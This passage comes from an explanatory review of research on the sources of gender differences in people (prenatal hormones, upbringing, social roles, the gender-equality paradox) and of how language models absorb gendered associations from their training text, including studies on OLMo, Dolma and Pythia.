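The averages could also hide differences between families. If traditional parents are harsher with sons and egalitarian parents are harsher with daughters, the two effects would cancel out. Hardly any of the studies recorded what the parents believed about gender, so Endendijk and colleagues couldn't test this. They cite other research that found larger and more consistent differences in the activities parents encourage, how they talk about gender, and the toys, clothes and chores they choose.

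Herlitz, Hönig and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review and New Analyses of the Gender-Equality Paradox*, describe their earlier study of sibling influence, which covered every three-child family in Sweden. They compared second-born children who had only sisters with those who had only brothers. At 16, girls were on average relatively stronger in verbal subjects and boys in numerical ones, but the sex of their siblings made no detectable difference to this pattern.

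This evidence counts against the idea that parents discipline boys into being forceful and girls into being docile. The meta-analyses of parental behaviour didn't measure how much children learn from example, from friends or from stories, so that question remains open.

### Roles that change faster than genes

The American psychologists Alice Eagly and Wendy Wood developed social role theory, which starts from the work adults do. In a society where women mostly look after homes and men mostly earn money, people see women being caring and men being assertive every day, and conclude that this is what women and men are like. They expect and reward this behaviour, and bring up children to match. In later versions, biology helps to explain the original division of labour. Men are stronger on average and women bear and nurse children, so in some economies it was efficient for them to do different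 work. The theory predicts that if the division of labour changes, psychological differences will eventually change too.

In many countries, women entered paid work, universities and professions such as law and medicine in large numbers within two or three generations. Genes can't have changed much in that time, so biology had not fixed the earlier division of labour. This is weaker evidence about temperament, because a woman can become a surgeon without having a different personality from her grandmother.

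Parenting changed over the same period. In the studies that Endendijk and colleagues pooled, parents in the 1970s and 1980s gave boys slightly more support for autonomy, and from 1990 they gave girls slightly more. But the results fit poorly with social role theory, which predicts that parents will use different kinds of control to prepare girls and boys for different roles. The theory also predicts larger differences in poorer families and less equal cultures. The data showed neither pattern, though few studies covered those groups.

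Norms can outlast the work that produced them. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn (2013), in *On the Origins of Gender Roles*, tested the old hypothesis that plough farming led people to see the home as women's natural place. Ploughing takes more upper-body strength than digging with a hoe, so in plough-using societies men tended to work the fields and women worked nearer the home. The economists found that descendants of these societies have less equal attitudes to gender roles today, and that fewer of the women have jobs, take part in politics or run businesses.

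Places where farmers used ploughs may differ from other places in many ways, including their present laws and economies, so Alesina and colleagues also studied the children of immigrants in Europe and the United States. *On the Origins of Gender Roles* reports that among people born and raised in the same country, those with plough-using ancestors still held less equal beliefs about gender. They live under the same laws as their neighbours, and few are likely to have used a plough themselves, so they probably learned these beliefs from their families or communities. The economists caution that this doesn't mean only history matters. The study is good evidence that people learn norms from earlier generations, but it concerns beliefs about what women should do, so we can learn little from it about why women and men differ in temperament.

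### Girls with high androgen levels before birth

The best human evidence for biology comes from a genetic condition called congenital adrenal hyperplasia (CAH), which affects about one baby in 16,000. The adrenal glands of a fetus with CAH can't make enough of the hormone cortisol, and they turn its ingredients into androgens, such as testosterone, instead. A girl with CAH therefore has far more androgen before birth than other girls. Doctors usually notice the condition at birth because her genitals look partly male, and they treat her to bring her hormones to normal levels. Her parents raise her as a girl. CAH is one of the closest natural equivalents to an experiment that gives some babies extra hormones at random, which would be unethical to run.

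Hines and colleagues count over a dozen studies from several countries in which girls with CAH were more interested than other girls in boys' usual toys, activities and playmates. About 30 per cent of women with CAH are not exclusively or almost exclusively heterosexual, compared with 5 per cent or fewer of women in general. Between 1 and 3 per cent of women with CAH come to live as men.

The androgens might not be the cause. *Fetal Androgens and Human Sexual Orientation* notes that parents who see masculine genitals at birth may treat their daughter more like a boy. Girls with CAH also had too little cortisol before birth and take medication for years afterwards. Boys with CAH help to rule out those two explanations. They have the same cortisol shortage and take the same drugs, but their androgen levels before birth are largely normal, and they don't play in a more masculine way than other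 boys. Hines and colleagues also cite healthy children who played in a more masculine way after their mothers took androgen-like drugs in pregnancy.

People with complete androgen insensitivity have a Y chromosome and working testes, but their cells can't respond to androgens. They look like girls at birth, and as children they play much as girls do. This shows that a Y chromosome alone doesn't produce boyish play. But because parents raise these children as girls, their play could reflect their upbringing, their insensitivity to androgens, or both.

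*Gender Development in 46,XY DSD* comes closer to doing so, with a comparison of children who have XY chromosomes and conditions that left them partially exposed to androgens. Some were raised as girls and others as boys. Those raised as girls had more masculine interests than girls without the exposure, but were more feminine than the children raised as boys, which suggests that both hormones and upbringing had an effect.

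In *Prenatal androgen exposure alters girls' responses to information indicating gender-appropriate behaviour*, Hines, Pasterski and colleagues (2016) looked at how hormones and learning might work together. They tested 43 girls with CAH, 41 unaffected girls from the same families and two similar groups of boys, all aged 4 to 11. The researchers told each child that, for example, a green balloon was for boys and a silver one was for girls, and they labelled xylophones in two colours the same way. Once the children had learned the labels, the researchers filmed each one playing with the toys for five minutes.

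Girls with CAH had a weaker preference than the other girls for toys labelled "for girls". The difference was 0.76 when researchers asked which toys they liked better, and 0.54 in their play. Girls with CAH remembered the labels as well as the other girls did. In a second test, children watched women and men choose between pairs of neutral objects, such as a pen and a pencil. Girls with CAH copied the women somewhat less (d = 0.41), but this difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

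The children had just learned from an adult that silver balloons are for girls, but how much they acted on this was related to their hormone levels before birth. Androgens may therefore have some of their effect through socialisation, by making a girl less responsive to what people tell her about how girls behave.

Brain scans also provide some evidence. Kurth, Gaser and colleagues (2025), in *Enduring prenatal androgen effects on the female brain*, used software trained on the scans of 528 people to place brains on a scale from 0 (the average woman) to 1 (the average man). On average, the 33 women with CAH fell between the other women and the men, 0.69 standard deviations from the other women. Earlier and mostly smaller studies had not found this, and Kurth and colleagues say that a direct link between the anatomy and behaviour has yet to be established.

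The case for biology is strong for toys and interests, but weaker for much of what Millett called temperament. Berenbaum and Beltz conclude in *How early hormones shape gender development* that androgens before birth affect spatial ability and interests, including adult careers, but have relatively little effect on gender identity. Hines and colleagues find the evidence on spatial ability inconsistent, and note that the study with the largest sample and the most sensitive measure found no advantage for females with CAH. Two research groups have found more physical aggression in females with CAH, but the evidence for lower empathy comes from a single study.

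### What twin studies measure

People often cite twin studies in this debate too. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait, genes are probably part of the reason. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that goes with genetic differences, is

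h² = 2(r_identical − r_fraternal)

where each r is the correlation between twins of that kind. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.3, heritability is 0.4, or 40 per cent. Herlitz and colleagues cite estimates of 30 to 55 per cent for psychological traits.

These figures are about why individuals differ from one another, not why the average woman differs from the average man. If every school trained girls to lower their voices by the same amount, genes could still account for all the variation in loudness among girls and among boys, even though the gap between the sexes came entirely from training.

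### Do differences grow where women are more equal?

If socialisation causes gender differences, they should shrink as countries become more equal. Balducci (2025), in *The Gender Equality Paradox in Science, Technology, Engineering, and Mathematics Education*, contrasts this prediction with the opposite one, that differences will grow. People who predict growth usually reason that women and men will follow inborn preferences when free to do so.

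Falk and Hermle (2019), in *Relationship of Gender Differences in Preferences to Economic Development and Gender Equality*, seemed to support the second view. They used data from 80,000 people in 76 countries on trust, patience, altruism, willingness to take risks, and readiness to return favours and punish unfair treatment. Women and men differed more on these measures in richer and more gender-equal countries. Cerioli and Formozov (2024), in *More on the Influence of Gender Equality on Gender Differences*, reproduced the main results but questioned several of the choices behind them.

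Results for other traits are mixed. Herlitz and colleagues reviewed 54 articles and ran new analyses on 27 meta-analyses and large studies. In countries with better living conditions, the sexes differed more in personality, verbal ability, memory for events and negative emotions, and less in mathematics, sexual behaviour and what they wanted in a partner. The team says its data can't show what causes these patterns.

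Critics argue that much of the pattern is a statistical artefact. Researchers usually subtract men's average from women's in each country and correlate the result with a measure of equality. If women's and men's averages vary equally across countries, that correlation is

r(W − M, E) = (r_WE − r_ME) / √(2(1 − r_WM))

where W and M are the two averages and E is equality. Countries where women score high on a trait are usually countries where men do too, so r_WM is close to 1 and the denominator is small. Suppose that equality correlates at 0.30 with women's scores and 0.20 with men's, and that the two sets of scores correlate at 0.95. The formula gives 0.10 / 0.316, or about 0.32, so two very similar relationships yield what looks like a substantial effect. Asterisk's *The gender equality paradox that wasn't* describes a 2024 reanalysis from the University of Helsinki, which found that published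 studies had overestimated the effect by about 60 per cent on average.

Countries also differ in ways other than equality. Uppsala University's *Western standards behind the gender-equality paradox* (2025) summarises work by Mathias Berggren and Robin Bergh, who noticed that the more equal countries in these studies were all Western. Western researchers had designed many of the questionnaires, and some work badly elsewhere. An item such as "I tend to vote for liberal politicians" reveals little about personality in a country with limited voting rights. When Berggren and Bergh grouped countries by culture and accounted for measurement quality, the link between equality and larger gender differences disappeared. As Asterisk reports, cold weather predicted the gender gaps about as well as equality did.

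Similar countries vary less in equality, so comparing only them could make a real effect harder to detect, and it is useful to follow the same countries over time. Asterisk cites a study of 32 European countries from 2002 to 2016, in which rising equality was either unrelated to differences between men's and women's values or accompanied by smaller differences. In another European study, girls' and boys' career aspirations grew more alike between 2006 and 2018 as equality improved.

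Experiments are rarer, but *Partner preferences for resources adapt to income and gender economic inequality* (2026) reports one that varied people's income and the economic inequality between the sexes. Both affected how much people valued a partner's resources. The paper also concludes that neither evolutionary psychology nor social role theory has clear support as an explanation of what women and men want in a partner.

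Even if the paradox were real, it wouldn't show that the differences are inborn. A country can score well on equality in pay and parliamentary seats while parents there still buy dolls for girls and trucks for boys. The paradox's disappearance doesn't show that the differences are learned either, since inborn differences might be about the same size everywhere.

### A difference in traits is not yet a ranking

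Some people have used the paradox to argue that equality policies are pointless. That argument confuses what causes average differences in traits with what keeps men ranked above women. Some opponents of the hierarchy make the same mistake when they feel obliged to deny that hormones have any effect.

If hormones fully explained why more women than men want to look after children, that would help to explain who takes nursery jobs, but not why those jobs pay badly or why a husband should control his wife's money. Even if every difference were learned, the ranking of men above women could still rest on property and force, as MacKinnon's theory implies, and could survive if people stopped learning those differences.

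The plough example involves both biology and learning. Men's greater strength is largely biological, and it mattered because using a plough takes strength. If the hypothesis is right, this difference led to a division of labour and then to a norm, which persists among people whose work doesn't require such strength. Biology would then help explain how the ranking began, and learning would help explain why it continues.

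The two questions are partly connected, because a modest difference in averages can become a large imbalance among people with extreme scores. Suppose that a single trait determined who ran large companies, that men scored half a standard deviation higher on it, and that only the top one in a thousand people qualified. Women would then make up about 15 per cent of chief executives, or 75 at the world's 500 largest companies. The actual number in 2007 was ten. This generous assumption would account for much of the imbalance, but not all of it. It also takes for granted that companies should reward that trait above all others, which is part of what a theory of hierarchy has to explain.

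### What a learner without hormones can show

A language model has no hormones or body, and no one raises it as a girl or a boy. Its weights start out random, so if it writes "she" after "nurse" after pretraining, it must have learned that association from the text. This shows that at least one kind of learner can pick up gendered associations from text alone, without inborn ideas about gender or any experience of having a sex. Studies of children could hardly show this, because no child learns only from text.

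It doesn't follow that human differences come from the same source. Imagine two societies in which nine in ten nurses are women. In one, hormones make more women than men want to do the work. In the other, parents and schools steer girls into it. Writers in both would mostly call nurses "she", and models trained on their writing would learn much the same association. So we can't tell from the association why most nurses are women. If some writers discussed the reasons, a model would learn what they believed, which could be wrong.

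A model's associations also differ in kind from the preferences that researchers study in children. In the balloon experiment, girls with CAH knew which toys were "for girls" as well as the other girls did, but were less inclined to choose them. A model that can complete a sentence about which balloon is for girls shows that knowledge, but it has no liking for either balloon that hormones or upbringing could explain. It was also trained on far more text than any child could hear or read, so text being enough for a model doesn't mean that the amount a child encounters would be enough for the child.

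## How does predicting text put social hierarchy into a model?

Pretraining links "nurse" with "she" if the words often appear together in the corpus. The strength of the link depends on the rule used to score the model's predictions during training.

### Why the best prediction copies the text

At each position in a passage, the model gives some probability p to the token that actually follows. The software then computes a penalty, −log p, which is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Training tries to minimise the average penalty, known as the loss:

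L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

N is the number of tokens in the corpus, xₜ is the token at position t, and the vertical bar means "given the tokens before it".

As an invented example, suppose that the words "The pharmacist said that" occur many times in a corpus, followed by "he" in 60 per cent of cases and "she" in 40 per cent. If the model gives "he" a probability of p and "she" the rest, its average penalty at this point is

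L(p) = −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, a model that splits its bet evenly has an average penalty of 0.693. A model that puts 90 per cent on "he" does worse, at 0.984, because it pays heavily whenever the next word is "she". The lowest possible penalty is 0.673, and the model reaches it when p is exactly 0.6. (The slope of the curve, −0.6/p + 0.4/(1 − p), is zero there.)

The same reasoning applies to any split, so the ideal predictor reproduces the frequencies in its corpus for each context. Resnik puts this formally, saying that a language model fits perfectly only if it gives texts the same probabilities as the language itself does. The loss therefore penalises a model for exaggerating a stereotype as well as for missing it. The loss also does not depend on which group ranks higher, so a corpus from a society ruled by women would train a model in the same way.

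Most passages longer than a few words occur once or never, so a model can't rely on stored counts and has to use what it has learned from similar passages. Resnik explains how this can link words that never appear together. *Les Misérables* and the battle of Thermopylae are seldom mentioned together, but "outnumbered" often appears near each of them, which gives a model evidence that the two have something in common. In the same way, a model might put "she" after "phlebotomist" (someone who draws blood) mainly because the word appears in the same sort of sentence as "nurse".

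The context also contains clues about who is writing. Different words follow "a wife should" in a 1950s etiquette manual and in an essay by Kate Millett, and a model has to learn both patterns to predict well. A base model's output therefore doesn't reflect a single opinion about wives. When a prompt gives few clues about its source, the model's probabilities resemble an average over the kinds of writing in which the sentence might occur, weighted toward the most common kinds.

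### From probabilities to words

To produce text, a program has to choose a word from the model's probabilities. It may draw at random in proportion to them, so that "he" appears 60 per cent of the time. Most programs also have a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probabilities before the draw:

pᵢ′ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. At 0.7, the 0.6 for "he" becomes 0.482 and the 0.4 for "she" becomes 0.270. Dividing each by their sum gives about 64 and 36 per cent. The table shows the percentages of "he" and "she" for three invented corpora.

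| Split in the text | T = 1 | T = 0.7 | T = 0.2 | Always the likeliest word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 | 51 / 49 | 55 / 45 | 100 / 0 |
| 60 / 40 | 60 / 40 | 64 / 36 | 88 / 12 | 100 / 0 |
| 90 / 10 | 90 / 10 | 96 / 4 | over 99.9 / under 0.1 | 100 / 0 |

If 40 per cent of the pharmacists in a corpus are women, a program that always picks the most likely word will produce only male pharmacists. This amplification comes from the way the program picks words, and the model itself may have learned the frequencies correctly. Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher (2025), in *Gender Trouble in Language Models*, point out that chatbot users typically get one answer to each question, so at a low temperature they see only the most likely wording. In this example, they would see no female pharmacists.

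### Text as a record of society

A model that reproduced its training text perfectly would still give a distorted picture of society. People who publish a lot influence a corpus more than people who publish little, and they choose whom to write about. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal et al., 2024) cites research finding that women were the subjects of fewer than 18 per cent of Wikipedia's biographies.

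Descriptions of characters can also vary with the author's gender. In *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions*, Wan, Lin and Kreiss (2026) trained a program to predict how strongly Americans today associate a physical description with women or men, then applied it to 100 works of fiction from before 1923. Male authors described male characters in slightly less feminine terms than female authors did (4.06 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale).

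Repetition further skews the training data. A news story that 500 websites have copied counts 500 times in training unless the developers remove the duplicates, and a famous novel appears again in quotations, summaries and school essays. Writers also leave out much of what they take for granted.

Even so, text changes when society does. Garg, Schiebinger and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Word Embeddings Quantify 100 Years of Gender and Ethnic Stereotypes*. They used word embeddings, an older technique that represents each word as a list of numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists, so researchers can measure whether "engineer" is closer to words for men or words for women. The team used separate embeddings for each decade of twentieth-century English and compared them with the US census.

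In every decade from 1910 to 1990, occupations with more women were closer to words for women. Occupations overall were closer to words for men, but this gap narrowed from the 1950s to the 1990s as women entered more of them. The gender associations of adjectives changed most sharply between the 1960s and the 1970s, at the height of the American women's movement. Words such as "logical" and "thoughtful" moved closer to words for women, especially after the 1960s, while words about physical appearance showed no clear trend.

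This supports the prediction that text from periods with different norms should differ in the matching direction. But the embeddings reflected beliefs as well as employment. For present-day news text, Garg and colleagues compared each occupation's position in the embedding with the share of women in that occupation and with ratings of how stereotypically male or female people considered it. When they included both in one statistical model, the ratings still predicted the position, but the employment figures no longer added anything detectable. They also warn that writing from 1910 may not reflect what most people thought then.

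Comparisons between places are harder to interpret. *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language are stronger in more economically developed and individualistic countries* covers Wikipedia text in 82 languages and other web text in 75. It measures whether words for men are associated more strongly than words for women with careers over family, and with science or mathematics over the arts. The associations were stronger in richer countries, although people might expect wealth to weaken traditional roles. Who writes online, and about what, varies by country, so stronger stereotypes in a language's web pages needn't mean stronger stereotypes among its speakers.

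### From a corpus to a model

Researchers need access to a model's training data to find out what the model does with such text, but most companies keep that data secret. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, published both its model OLMo and the training corpus, Dolma, which contains about three trillion tokens. Thaler and colleagues used them to trace such a bias from a complete pretraining corpus into a model's output, and believe they were the first to do so thoroughly.

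The study sampled 100,000 documents from Dolma for each of 220 occupations and counted gendered words such as "she", "husband" and "daughter" in sentences that mentioned the occupation. Only 28 of the occupations occurred more often with words for women, and most of these were in care, housework and support. "Homemaker" had the highest share of words for women, at 84.8 per cent. Dolma reflected the division of labour, but women's share of most occupations was lower in the text than in the American workforce.

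These counts are approximate. *Sexist textbooks*, a study of 1,255 schoolbooks from 34 countries, notes that this kind of counting would treat "he went to the doctor" as evidence of a male doctor. If a corpus mentions men more often overall, the method will make almost every occupation look somewhat more male than it is.

The team then gave OLMo's base model openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and let it continue. Women's share of each occupation in the model's text correlated closely with their share in the Dolma corpus, but was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. It was 15.7 points lower in farming, fishing and forestry and 12.6 points lower among health professionals. It was higher only in cleaning and home maintenance, by 2.7 points.

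Thaler and colleagues call this amplification, which is accurate on average because the output was further from an even split than the corpus was. But most sectors moved towards men, including personal care, whereas exaggerating every stereotype would have moved nurses and nannies further towards women. This suggests a general drift towards the male pronoun as much as a sharpening of each stereotype.

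An ideal predictor would show no drift, so the drift must have another cause. Temperature does not seem to be the main one. The team tried four ways of choosing words, including plain sampling at a temperature of 1, and method and prompt together accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the base model's results. The model may have learned imperfectly, or the comparison may be uneven. Sentences that begin "On a typical day, the plumber" are a tiny and unusual part of all sentences about plumbers, and women might make up a smaller share of the plumbers in them.

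The counting rule could also have contributed to the skew, because the team discarded texts that contained words for both genders. Imagine texts that each mention two people, with a 70 per cent chance that either is a man. After the mixed texts are discarded, 84 per cent of the rest would be about men. If the model's continuations were longer than the single sentences in the corpus count, this rule would have made them look more skewed.

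Amplification also varies by type of model and by stereotype. *From n-gram to Attention* (2025) compares transformers, the design behind current language models, with n-gram models, which predict the next word from only the last few. How n-gram models passed on bias depended heavily on the number of preceding words they used, while transformers were more stable. Some biases, such as those about sexual orientation, grew disproportionately.

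Further training reversed the direction in OLMo. In a version trained on examples of instructions and answers, women's share of the output was 10.5 points higher than in Dolma. In another, also trained on pairs of answers in which one was preferable, it was 27.1 points higher. In this second version, women gained about 51 points in engineering and architecture but only 10 in construction and 7 in installation and repair, and the output still associated some jobs with men.

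Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, repeated the exercise with OLMo 3, a later model from the same institute, and got a different result for the base model. They asked it for a short story about a worker without stating the worker's gender. For nearly all of 84 occupations, the share of women in the base model's stories was higher than in US labour statistics. After all the post-training stages, the odds of a woman were 3.14 times as high as in the base model, which would raise an occupation from 30 per cent women to about 57 per cent. The order of the occupations still followed the stereotypes, with secretaries most likely to be women and carpenters least likely.

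The two studies used different models, corpora and prompts, so it is hard to say why one base model favoured men and the other women. Gadhia and colleagues told their model to fill in missing details such as name, gender and ethnicity. That makes the opening read like a modern writing exercise, and such exercises may feature more women than ordinary prose does. Gadhia and colleagues didn't trace the stories back to OLMo 3's pretraining text, which might have explained the difference. Both studies found that the order of jobs by share of women stays much the same, even when the overall share changes a lot.

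### Larger models, and models beside people

If learning to predict text puts these patterns into a model, a better predictor should pick them up more fully. Hafner and colleagues found some evidence of this when they tested 16 models from five families, with 60 million to about 70 billion weights. They gave each model openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and recorded the probabilities of endings such as "a man", "a woman" and "nonbinary". All 16 favoured endings that match the usual equation of sex with gender, and this preference tended to be stronger in larger models (a rank correlation of 0.89).

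The families also differ in their training text and design, which makes the effect of size hard to isolate. Within each family, however, the largest model scored higher than the smallest. This is expected given the loss function, because most sentences about testosterone and people are about men, and a larger model can match such frequencies more closely, along with the other patterns that make it useful.

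Some models assigned terms such as "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" (a term some Indigenous North Americans use) lower probabilities than random nouns such as "windscreen". Hafner and colleagues take this to mean that the models may not have learned that the words refer to people. A simpler explanation might be partly that the words are rare, since rare words that span several tokens tend to get low probabilities whatever a model has learned about them.

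Models' associations can also be weaker than people's. Wan and colleagues collected 316 physical descriptions, such as "a chiseled jawline", and asked 304 Americans how likely someone would be to say each about a woman, a man or a non-binary person. The question was about common usage rather than personal belief, which suits a comparison with a text predictor. Fifty-three per cent of the descriptions had a significantly stronger association with one gender than with the others, although many writers treat such descriptions as neutral.

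The researchers then put the same question to 16 language models, some of them base models. The average correlation with people's ratings ranged from 0.17 for GPT-OSS-20B to 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models' ratings fell in the middle of the scale more often than people's did and at the ends less often, so the models did not exaggerate the stereotypes here. This may be partly a statistical effect, because people disagree with one another, and a model that predicted their average would look more moderate than individuals do. Giving a rating is also a different task from continuing a story, and a model could be moderate in one and extreme in the other.

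### Does bias follow from what a language model is?

Resnik argues that harmful bias is inevitable in language models as currently designed, because they are trained to match human text as closely as possible. People's stereotypes helped to produce that text, so a model that matches it well will almost certainly learn those stereotypes, along with grammar and facts. Training scores a model only on its predictions, so it cannot separate the patterns we want to keep from those we don't.

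The example is again a nurse. Nurses are health workers by definition. They often wear blue at work, which is only a fact about the present but is harmless to use. They are also more likely than average to wear a dress to a formal occasion, because most of them are women. This is also statistically true, but it would be rude for a guest to assume that a woman in a dress was a nurse and that a man in a suit was not. According to Resnik, a model has all three facts only as patterns of words, with nothing to mark the first as a definition or the third as an unfair basis for a guess.

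That may underestimate what word patterns contain. A corpus mentions many male nurses but hardly any nurses with no connection to health care, so treating a nurse's gender as variable and the connection to health as fixed should help a model predict text. People also write about which assumptions are rude, and a model can learn to predict that writing too. Resnik accepts that models can describe such distinctions and admits he has no formal proof that they fail to represent them. He replies that a model's ability to describe a distinction doesn't show that it uses the distinction elsewhere. He cites research in which models described African Americans in flattering terms when asked directly but still showed prejudice against text in African American dialect.

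The argument is more convincing as a claim about what training rewards. Suppose a corpus refers to nine in ten nurses as "she". A model that gave "he" and "she" equal chances, to avoid an unfair assumption, would have an average penalty of 0.693 when predicting the pronoun, compared with 0.325 for a model that followed the corpus. Pretraining pushes every model towards the corpus's proportions, regardless of what text the model can produce about fairness.

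But the conclusion assumes, as Resnik largely acknowledges, that the corpus is a vast and unselective sample of human writing and that the model learns from text alone. Developers might avoid the problem by choosing their text carefully, but only retraining can show whether this works. He also reports finding hardly any systematic studies of harm from biased models outside the laboratory, so the claim that learned patterns lead to actual harm needs separate evidence.

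Some preferences may not come from the corpus. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examines how models favour some countries over others and concludes that post-training shapes these preferences. This is consistent with Resnik's claim that human feedback replaces one set of biases with those of a much smaller group of people.

Once people have written stereotyped text, the argument needs only a learner that matches frequencies and generalises from them to explain uptake.

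### Associations and rankings

Most of this evidence is about associations, and an association alone doesn't rank one group above another. A model that writes "she" after "nurse" and "he" after "carpenter" has linked each job with a gender, but that doesn't mean it ranks nurses below carpenters or women below men. To show that a model has learned a ranking, researchers need to find that it associates something people value, such as competence, authority or respect, more with one group than with another.

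Researchers can measure this directly. *Using word embeddings to investigate cultural biases*, a review, describes how they place a word on a scale between opposites such as "good" and "bad" or "smart" and "dumb". In one study it covers, Kurdi and colleagues did this for 20 social groups, including professionals, the unemployed, Christians and Muslims, using 600 billion tokens of online text. Groups that the text associated with warmth also tended to be associated with competence. Some groups therefore scored higher on both scales, which is much closer to a ranking than a link between a group and a job is.

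Some of the clearest results on gender come from Garg and colleagues, who found that words about intelligence were much closer to words for men than to words for women early in the twentieth century, and that the gap later shrank. Expectation states theory treats this kind of belief about competence as a source of rank. The ranking by ethnicity in the same study is even plainer, since the adjectives closest to Asian surnames before 1950 included "barbaric" and "monstrous".

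Stories can contain an unequal relationship even when they praise both parties. *The Cinderella Complex* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) analysed 7,226 books and thousands of film synopses and scripts, and found that female characters depended on male ones for their happiness. A model that learned to continue such stories could reproduce the dependence without describing women as inferior. But this study and the embedding studies are evidence about what text contains, and none of them tested whether a language model passes the ranking on.

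Gadhia and colleagues' study of OLMo 3 used a program to score regard, which is how favourably a text portrays a person. When the prompt stated the worker's gender, the base model's stories portrayed women slightly more favourably than men, by 0.2 standard deviations. The worker's occupation had about ten times as large an effect. Teachers scored highest and mechanics lowest, and nurses scored above engineers, so the jobs that the model linked with women were not the ones it portrayed least favourably.

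That is evidence against a simple ranking of men above women, at least in short stories from one model. It doesn't rule out a hierarchy, because people can admire those they underpay and don't promote. If a story praises a nurse for her devotion and a surgeon for his judgement, the two may score equally on regard even though only the surgeon gives orders. To detect that difference, researchers would have to record who decides, who obeys and who gets paid.

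The most direct evidence that a model has learned to rank one group below another concerns people outside the categories of man and woman. Hafner and colleagues gave models the opening "The person who is nonbinary has" and compared the probability of each of 110 illnesses with its probability after "The person who is a man has". Words such as "transgender" and "genderqueer" consistently raised the probabilities of mental illnesses relative to physical ones. Because each comparison used the same illness, the rarity of its name can't explain the difference.

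Describing someone as ill is not an insult, and some of the pattern may come from medical writing about distress or from accounts of mistreatment. But for much of the twentieth century, psychiatric manuals classified gender variance as a disorder, which gave doctors power over who could have treatment. The models learned from text partly shaped by such judgements. If a clinic used one of these models to help diagnose patients, it might attribute a transgender patient's physical symptoms to mental illness, and the patient could wait longer for treatment than a cisgender man with the same complaint.

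## Does changing the text change the hierarchy a model learns?

Researchers can edit a model's training text and train it again, whereas they can't rerun a person's childhood. If pretraining resembles socialisation, a model trained on different text should learn different norms. Some researchers have tested this by swapping words in part of a modern corpus. Others have given an already trained model extra training on books from one decade, or trained new models almost entirely on old text.

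### Swapping "he" for "she" late in training

*Pythia* (2023), by Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, reported an early experiment. The team trained 16 language models, small by the standards of 2026, and published them with their training text, the order in which it was used, and 154 saved copies of each model from different points in training. Researchers could therefore start from a late copy, change the remaining text and repeat the rest of the training.

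Biderman and colleagues did this with models of four sizes. They went back to the point where 7 per cent of the training (21 billion tokens) remained and replaced the masculine pronouns in the remaining text with feminine ones. The other words and their order stayed the same. This mattered because two models trained on entirely different corpora would differ in too many ways to compare, and even the order of the text may affect how biased a model becomes.

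The main test was WinoBias, a collection of sentences about people in various jobs. The score was how often a model gave the stereotyped pronoun for a job a higher probability than the other pronoun. The score fell at all four model sizes, and the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, went from favouring the stereotyped pronoun to favouring the other one.

A second test, CrowS-Pairs, compares the probability of a stereotyped sentence with that of a less stereotyped version. Bias fell on this test too, especially in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. But the scores fluctuated during training, and the team could not tell whether the bias was changing or the test was unreliable.

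The swap was crude because it removed nearly all masculine pronouns from the last stretch of training, whatever the text was about. The models may have learned to expect "she" everywhere, but the largest model's score of below half suggests that the swap also changed how it linked pronouns to particular jobs. A model that always chose "she" would match the stereotype about nurses and contradict the one about carpenters, so it would score half on a test with equal numbers of each. Biderman and colleagues suggest, only as a hypothesis, that larger models learn more complex links of this kind and therefore respond more strongly to the change.

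The timing of the swap is relevant to Berger and Luckmann's view that early lessons last longest. In the largest model, changing the last 7 per cent of the training was enough to reverse the usual stereotype, which the first 93 per cent had taught. The same team also found that the passages a model could recite word for word came about as often from early in training as from late.

Neither result suggests that early text affects a model more than later text. But reciting a passage is different from following a norm, and Biderman and colleagues did not test the same swap at the start of training. A direct test would give two models the same edited text, one at the start of training and the other at the end, and compare the finished models.

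### Swapping pronouns only where a job appears

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a more selective change. They used two sizes of OLMo 2, with about 1 billion and 7 billion weights. OLMo 2 is a successor to the OLMo model that Thaler and colleagues studied.

Their test used 783 pairs of WinoBias sentences. One sentence reads "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design", and its partner has "he" instead of "she". For each sentence, a program prompts the model to identify the person the pronoun refers to, and records the job with the higher probability as the model's answer. The right answer is the developer with either pronoun, because disliking a design is a reason to argue with the person who made it.

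The team measured bias as

bias = accuracy on stereotyped sentences − accuracy on counter-stereotyped sentences

A sentence counts as stereotyped if the pronoun matches the sex of most people in that job, according to US labour statistics. If a model got 80 per cent of the stereotyped sentences right and 50 per cent of the others, for example, its bias would be 30 percentage points.

For each size of model, the researchers took two saved copies from early in pretraining. They picked out the sentence pairs on which the later copy got the stereotyped version right and the other version wrong. Then they searched the text that the model had read between the two copies for documents mentioning the jobs in those pairs. Where the job was one that mostly men do, they made the pronouns in the document feminine. In a separate run, they made the pronouns masculine in documents about jobs that mostly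 women do. Finally, they went back to the earlier copy and trained it on the edited text, for 500 steps in the smaller model and 150 in the larger. (A step is one adjustment of the weights.)

This way of choosing sentences could produce a misleading improvement. Repeating a stretch of training exactly still produces a slightly different model, which Nadkarni and colleagues attribute to how the training runs across many processors. If a model fails a set of questions after one run, it will therefore probably get some of them right after a second, whatever the text. To allow for this, the team compared three runs using the changed text with three using the original.

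The edited text reduced bias in both sizes of model and for both kinds of job. The smaller model started out more biased and improved more. On CrowS-Pairs, Biderman and colleagues found the largest improvement in bigger models, but those also started out more biased. The two teams edited different amounts of text at opposite ends of training, so their results don't show whether size makes a model easier to change.

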